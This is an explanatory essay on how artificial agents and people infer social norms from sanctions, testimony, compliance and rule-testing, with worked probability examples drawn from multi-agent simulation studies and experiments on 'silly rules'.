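A park agent that can't tell whether a yell was about eating or littering asks a neighbour about both possible norms and adopts whatever the neighbour confirms. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* tested this check in the park with 100 agents and four punishers. When only punishers could confirm a norm, it took until iteration 91 for every agent to identify it. When any agent that already held the norm could confirm it, every agent had identified it by iteration 7. These figures come from one sample run of each version.

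Each agent asks one randomly chosen neighbour at a time, and only 4% of the agents are punishers, so an agent that needs a punisher's answer usually has to wait. In the faster version, the punishers confirm the norm to a few agents, which then confirm it to the rest.

Asking also makes up for missing sanctions, because a single yell is enough to make littering a candidate norm that the agent can ask about. The agent needs that first yell because it never asks the open question of what the norms are. The paper's reasons for this are that a full list could be long and mostly irrelevant, and that the neighbour could lie.

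A few answers from neighbours can replace watching many violations. Suppose neighbours answer correctly 80% of the time, whether or not the norm exists. Each "yes" then multiplies the odds of the norm by 4, and each "no" divides them by 4. On average, the newcomer needs five or six answers to raise the odds a hundredfold. With an enforcement rate of 5% and a mistaken-sanction rate of 1%, it would have to watch about 80 violations to learn as much.

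This calculation assumes that the neighbours' errors are independent. If ten neighbours all heard about the norm from the same punisher, and she is right 80% of the time, ten "yes" answers together raise the odds that the norm exists by a factor of 4, not a million. The faster version of verification makes shared sources more likely, because most of the agents that confirm a norm are repeating what somebody told them. The simulation has a setting for asking several neighbours, but the reported runs used only one. A newcomer that asks several should also ask how each of them learned the norm.

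The agent asks only about acts that it has seen somebody do before being sanctioned, so a liar can mislead it only about those. Nobody can convince it that feeding the ducks is forbidden unless it has seen somebody yelled at after feeding them. But eating is on nearly every agent's list of such acts, so one false "yes" could make an agent give up eating and tell others to do the same. A false "no" does less damage because the agent can ask somebody else after the next sanction, although that may be a long wait when enforcement is weak.

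A newcomer can also expose a mistaken sanction by asking a bystander about the rule. Asking the person who imposed the sanction is less useful, because someone who sincerely disapproves of apples and yells at a visitor for eating one will probably also say that the park forbids apples.

### Ignorance and disagreement

A newcomer that has asked nobody and one that has heard two residents contradict each other might both put the chance of a norm at 50%. They should act differently, because the first can learn a lot from its next question, while the second has found a real dispute. A 2024 proposal for learning norms from testimony uses belief functions to distinguish these cases. Belief functions come from the theory of evidence that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

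The learner divides a total weight of 1 among the possible answers and can leave some of it on "don't know". Suppose a resident says that feeding the ducks is forbidden, and the learner considers her 60% reliable. The learner puts 0.6 on "forbidden" and 0.4 on "don't know". It puts nothing on "allowed", because doubting the resident is no reason to believe the opposite of what she said.

To combine two statements, the learner multiplies their weights, discards the combinations that contradict each other and rescales the rest to add up to 1:

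| What the newcomer has heard | Forbidden | Allowed | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One resident says "forbidden" (60% reliable) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Two residents say "forbidden" (60% each) | 0.84 | 0 | 0.16 |
| One says "forbidden", one "allowed" (90% each) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

The weight on "forbidden" is the learner's belief in the norm. The norm's plausibility, meaning how far the evidence leaves room for it, is that belief plus the weight on "don't know". The learner accepts a norm if the average of belief and plausibility is at least 0.9, a threshold the proposal describes as arbitrary. In this example, one resident's statement gives an average of only 0.8, but statements from two residents give 0.92.

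The learner judges a speaker's reliability by how often the learner itself would tell the truth in the speaker's position, so it gives less weight to a waiter who tells a customer off while the boss is watching than to a friend who whispers advice. A software agent starts with no experience of such positions, and the proposal leaves this problem open. The method ignores a second copy of the same statement, but it treats statements from different speakers as independent. Ten neighbours repeating what one punisher said would therefore count as ten separate pieces of evidence. The proposal consists of definitions and proofs, with no experiment.

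Testimony also leaves out how often people enforce the norm. Residents may all say that littering is forbidden in a park where nobody has objected to it for years.

### Remembering other parks

When park agents could remember the norms of societies they had left, the share that had identified the norm rose from 47% to 77%, because returning agents could check an old norm with a neighbour at once. Such memories are less useful if norms change, but they can still greatly reduce how much behaviour an agent has to observe. Suppose an agent left a park with odds of 100 to 1 that it had a norm against littering. If there is a 10% chance that the norm has since disappeared, the odds are now about 8 to 1. At an enforcement rate of 5%, a newcomer that started with even odds would have to watch about 36 people litter to become that confident.

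### Breaking the rule to see what happens

The park agents could also test a candidate norm by dropping litter themselves. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* proposes this for future work and argues that it would solve the problem of lying neighbours.

Testing a rule by breaking it gives the newcomer the same evidence as watching somebody else break it, so littering once without being punished is little evidence against a norm where enforcement is weak. The table shows what it takes to raise the odds that the norm exists a hundredfold when it does exist, with e at 1%. The last column compares a test with asking a neighbour who is right 80% of the time.

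| Enforcement rate | Tests needed | Sanctions the tester receives | Tests that one answer is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 25% | 7.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 80 | 4.7 | 14 |
| 1% | 1,200 | 24 | 220 |

Testing a suspected norm by breaking it is therefore most useful where enforcement is strong, and asking about the norm is far better where enforcement is weak. The tester also has to consider the harm it does. At a 5% enforcement rate, it would leave 80 pieces of litter to establish that the park has a norm against littering. If the sanction is a ban from a trading site, the tester may be unable to test again.

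Testing does make up for a shortage of violations. If only 1% of acts are littering, an onlooker has to watch about 8,000 acts to see 80 violations, while a tester can produce them at will.

A tester can also separate things that always occur together. If everybody who litters has just eaten, watching can't distinguish "no littering" from "no littering straight after a meal", but a newcomer can test the difference by dropping an old ticket before lunch. At an enforcement rate of 25%, a yell would multiply the odds in favour of the broader rule by about 26, while silence would reduce them by only a quarter. This assumes that the residents treat the newcomer like everyone else. If they make allowances for strangers, silence is even weaker evidence.

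### Learning from compliance

When people obey a norm, there is nothing to punish, but they may visibly give something up, which can be evidence of the norm. The 2016 Bayesian learner used this evidence by comparing the route a traveller took with the other routes available. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* extends the idea to a learner that sees no sanctions at all.

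In this simulation, agents pick apples beside a river that gradually becomes polluted, which slows the apples' regrowth. Three experienced agents follow five norms. These include leaving apples where few remain and a rule that cleaners must clean the river once it is more than 30% dirty. The newcomer considers 68 candidate norms. For each one, it works out how attractive every action would be to an agent that wanted apples and respected that norm, then raises or lowers the norm's probability according to what the others do. It adopts a norm when that probability reaches 95%.

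The newcomer learned most of the five norms within 300 steps, where learners that work by trial and error need millions. It also adopted many norms that didn't exist. Here precision is the share of adopted norms that were real, and recall is the share of real norms that it adopted. (The 2016 study applied the same terms to routes.)

| Norms in force | Precision / recall after 75 steps | Precision / recall after 300 steps |
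|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% / 9% | 6% / 57% |
| 3 | 24% / 37% | 18% / 83% |
| 5 | 47% / 25% | 32% / 83% |

Judging from the final figures, the newcomer held about 13 norms, including about four of the five in force. Precision fell as the newcomer watched for longer, so more observation didn't remove the false norms.

Some of the false norms the newcomer inferred came from regularities in the environment. Because the agents cleaned the river regularly, it almost never became more than 55% dirty, and the newcomer never saw anybody move when it was, so it concluded that moving at such times was forbidden. Other false norms overlapped with real ones. A river that is more than 40% dirty is also more than 30% dirty, so evidence for a rule about one supports a rule about the other. The learner updates each norm separately to keep the calculation manageable, so it can't take into account that one norm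 already explains what it has seen.

The newcomer also missed a real norm, that farmers must pay their cleaner in apples. Farmers had to run after the cleaner to pay and often failed, which the newcomer took as a sign that they had no such duty. After 300 steps, it gave this norm a probability of only 40% on average.

Evidence from compliance can be as scarce as sanctions. In another experiment, agents died and inexperienced ones replaced them. A prohibition on picking apples where few remained survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations gradually disappeared even with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because a new cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from.

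Learners can even mistake each other's guesses for norms. Three agents that started without norms came to agree on several by trying out rules that the others' behaviour seemed to suggest. Many of these rules served no purpose. Because no sanctions enforced them, they were habits by the definition used here, although every agent was convinced they were norms.

#### How people separate norms from wishes

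People seem to use compliance and sanctions together to infer norms. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, showed 200 Americans two illustrated stories. In one, a diner leaves a tray on the table instead of returning it, and another diner either says nothing or asks them to return it. In the other, someone drops paper in the street and a passer-by either reacts or doesn't.

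Some participants estimated the ingredients of a Bayesian calculation, such as how likely a person who doesn't want to return a tray is to do so anyway if there is a norm. Others judged directly how likely a norm was after each event. Tan and Ong fed the first group's estimates into several models and compared the results with the second group's judgements. The table gives the correlations:

| Model | Tray | Litter |
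|---|---|---|
| Norms affect both what people want and what they do | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms affect only what people do | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms affect only what people want | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Wishes only, no norms | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only, no wishes | 0.384 | 0.461 |

The model that left out wishes did by far the worst, so participants evidently considered that someone might return a tray because they want to. How participants thought norms work is less clear, because the first model had the best average but did no better in the tray story than a model without norms.

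A violation lowered participants' belief in the norm, silence lowered it further, and an objection raised it again. This is how a Bayesian learner should respond. But the participants already knew both norms, and many were sure of them before the violation. Each story also contained only one violation, so the study can't show how people would react to twenty violations and a single objection.

#### Searching without a list

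The learners described so far choose from a fixed list, which can't cover rules with any number of conditions. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* replaces the list with a grammar that generates norms, and searches it as follows:

1. The learner generates a random norm from the grammar.
2. It picks one part of the norm and replaces it with another random part.
3. It keeps the new version if it is a better combination of simple and consistent with what the robot did. It sometimes keeps a worse one, so as not to get stuck.
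4. It repeats this thousands of times and sees which norms come up most often.

The grammar gives "no norm" a starting probability of 50% and favours short rules. In the robot-arm experiment, the learner ran ten searches of 4,800 steps. If it then followed the norm that came up most often, 77% to 98% of its behaviour complied with the real norm, even when the robot it had watched ignored that norm 55% of the time.

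Those scores are less impressive than they look, because the norm applied only after the robot had put a red block in zone 1. If one of the five blocks were red, a robot that placed blocks at random would comply at least 82% of the time. The searches also grew further apart when they should have converged. The researchers conclude that the method can find a good norm but may need longer searches before its probabilities can be trusted.

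#### Norm, preference or cost?

All of these methods rely on an assumption about what people would do if there were no norm. If that assumption is wrong, a preference or an inconvenience can look like a rule.

Suppose 90% of diners return their trays where a norm requires it. If only 30% would return them without a norm, a newcomer needs to watch about six diners to raise its odds that the norm exists a hundredfold. If 85% would return them anyway, perhaps because the tray station is next to the exit, it needs to watch more than 400. A newcomer that assumes 30% when the true figure is 85% could infer a norm that doesn't exist. In a restaurant with no norm, its odds in favour of one would nearly double with each diner on average, and after ten diners they would typically be about 600 times as high as at the start.

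Watching for longer makes this error worse, as it does with the bench by the overflowing bin. The newcomer can instead look for places where compliance takes effort, such as a restaurant where the tray station is at the far end of the room. It can also wait for a sanction. Even at an enforcement rate of 5%, one objection to an abandoned tray favours a norm over a habit by a factor of about 6. The newcomer can therefore use compliance to guess what the rule might be and rare sanctions to confirm that people object when it is broken.

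So far, learning norms from others' compliance looks more promising for purpose-built learners and people than for language models, which made little use of this evidence in the café test.

### Rules that give punishers practice

Many societies have rules about what colour to wear to a funeral or which hand to use for a task. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule silly if it has no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare. The arbitrary norms in Wynn and colleagues' debates were silly in this sense. The paper argues that silly rules can be useful to the society that has them.

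Members of a group need to know whether it still enforces its important rules, because if it doesn't, they may be safer elsewhere. If people rarely break those rules, members see little evidence either way. Silly rules give everybody more chances to see whether violations get punished. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?* phrases the members' question as "Are we still playing the game this way, or what?" According to an earlier version of the paper, *Legible Normativity*, simulated agents with lots of silly rules answered it faster and more accurately. Groups with silly rules also kept more members after something had shaken confidence in enforcement, as long as the rules weren't too burdensome.

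Silly rules reduce a learner's uncertainty about the enforcement rate by giving it more violations to observe. Suppose 1% of acts in a park are littering and punishers catch 25% of the littering. In 1,000 acts, a newcomer that knows the rule sees about ten violations, and its estimate of the enforcement rate is typically off by about 14 percentage points. If the park also has four silly rules, and people break each as often as they litter, the newcomer sees about 50 violations and the typical error falls to about 6 points.

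#### The poisonous berry

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a silly rule helps agents that learn everything by trial and error. Eight agents at a time collect berries, which come in 24 colours and are worth 4 points each. One colour is poisonous, but the poison takes effect only after 100 steps, when it cuts the value of every later berry to 1 point.

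The experiment had three conditions: no rules, a taboo on the poisonous berry, and a taboo on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. When an agent eats a taboo berry, it appears to change colour to the other agents. Any agent that then hits it with a beam gains 15 points, and the offender loses 35. If an agent hits another that hasn't broken a taboo, the attacker loses 20 points and the victim loses 35.

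Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, because the harm came too long after they ate the berry. A taboo helped by adding a penalty that could come much sooner. The agents became good at punishing before they began to avoid taboo berries.

Adding the silly taboo helped further. Agents spent less time poisoned, and later in training they ate fewer taboo berries in total, even though twice as many colours were taboo. They also punished more accurately, and no group with two taboos relapsed into punishing innocent agents, as some groups with one taboo did. This is probably because a second taboo gives agents more offenders to practise punishing while they are learning.

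Each correct punishment lowers the group's total score by 20 points, and enforcing the silly taboo prevents no poisoning because the berry is harmless. The groups with this taboo earned clearly more in total only in the third and fourth tenths of training. The benefit tended to be larger with more agents, more kinds of berry or a slower poison, though not consistently.

Köster and colleagues built the rules into the game, so a visible mark showed the agents who had broken a taboo. A newcomer that has to work out the rules for itself has a harder task, because each silly rule is one more norm to identify. For a counting learner, sanctions for silly violations also dilute the evidence for the important norms.

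The newcomer also has to assume that punishers treat silly and important rules alike, which can mislead it. The park's punishers caught 25% of littering but 5% of eating, so a newcomer that judged enforcement by what happened to people who ate would have expected to get away with littering 95% of the time instead of 75%.
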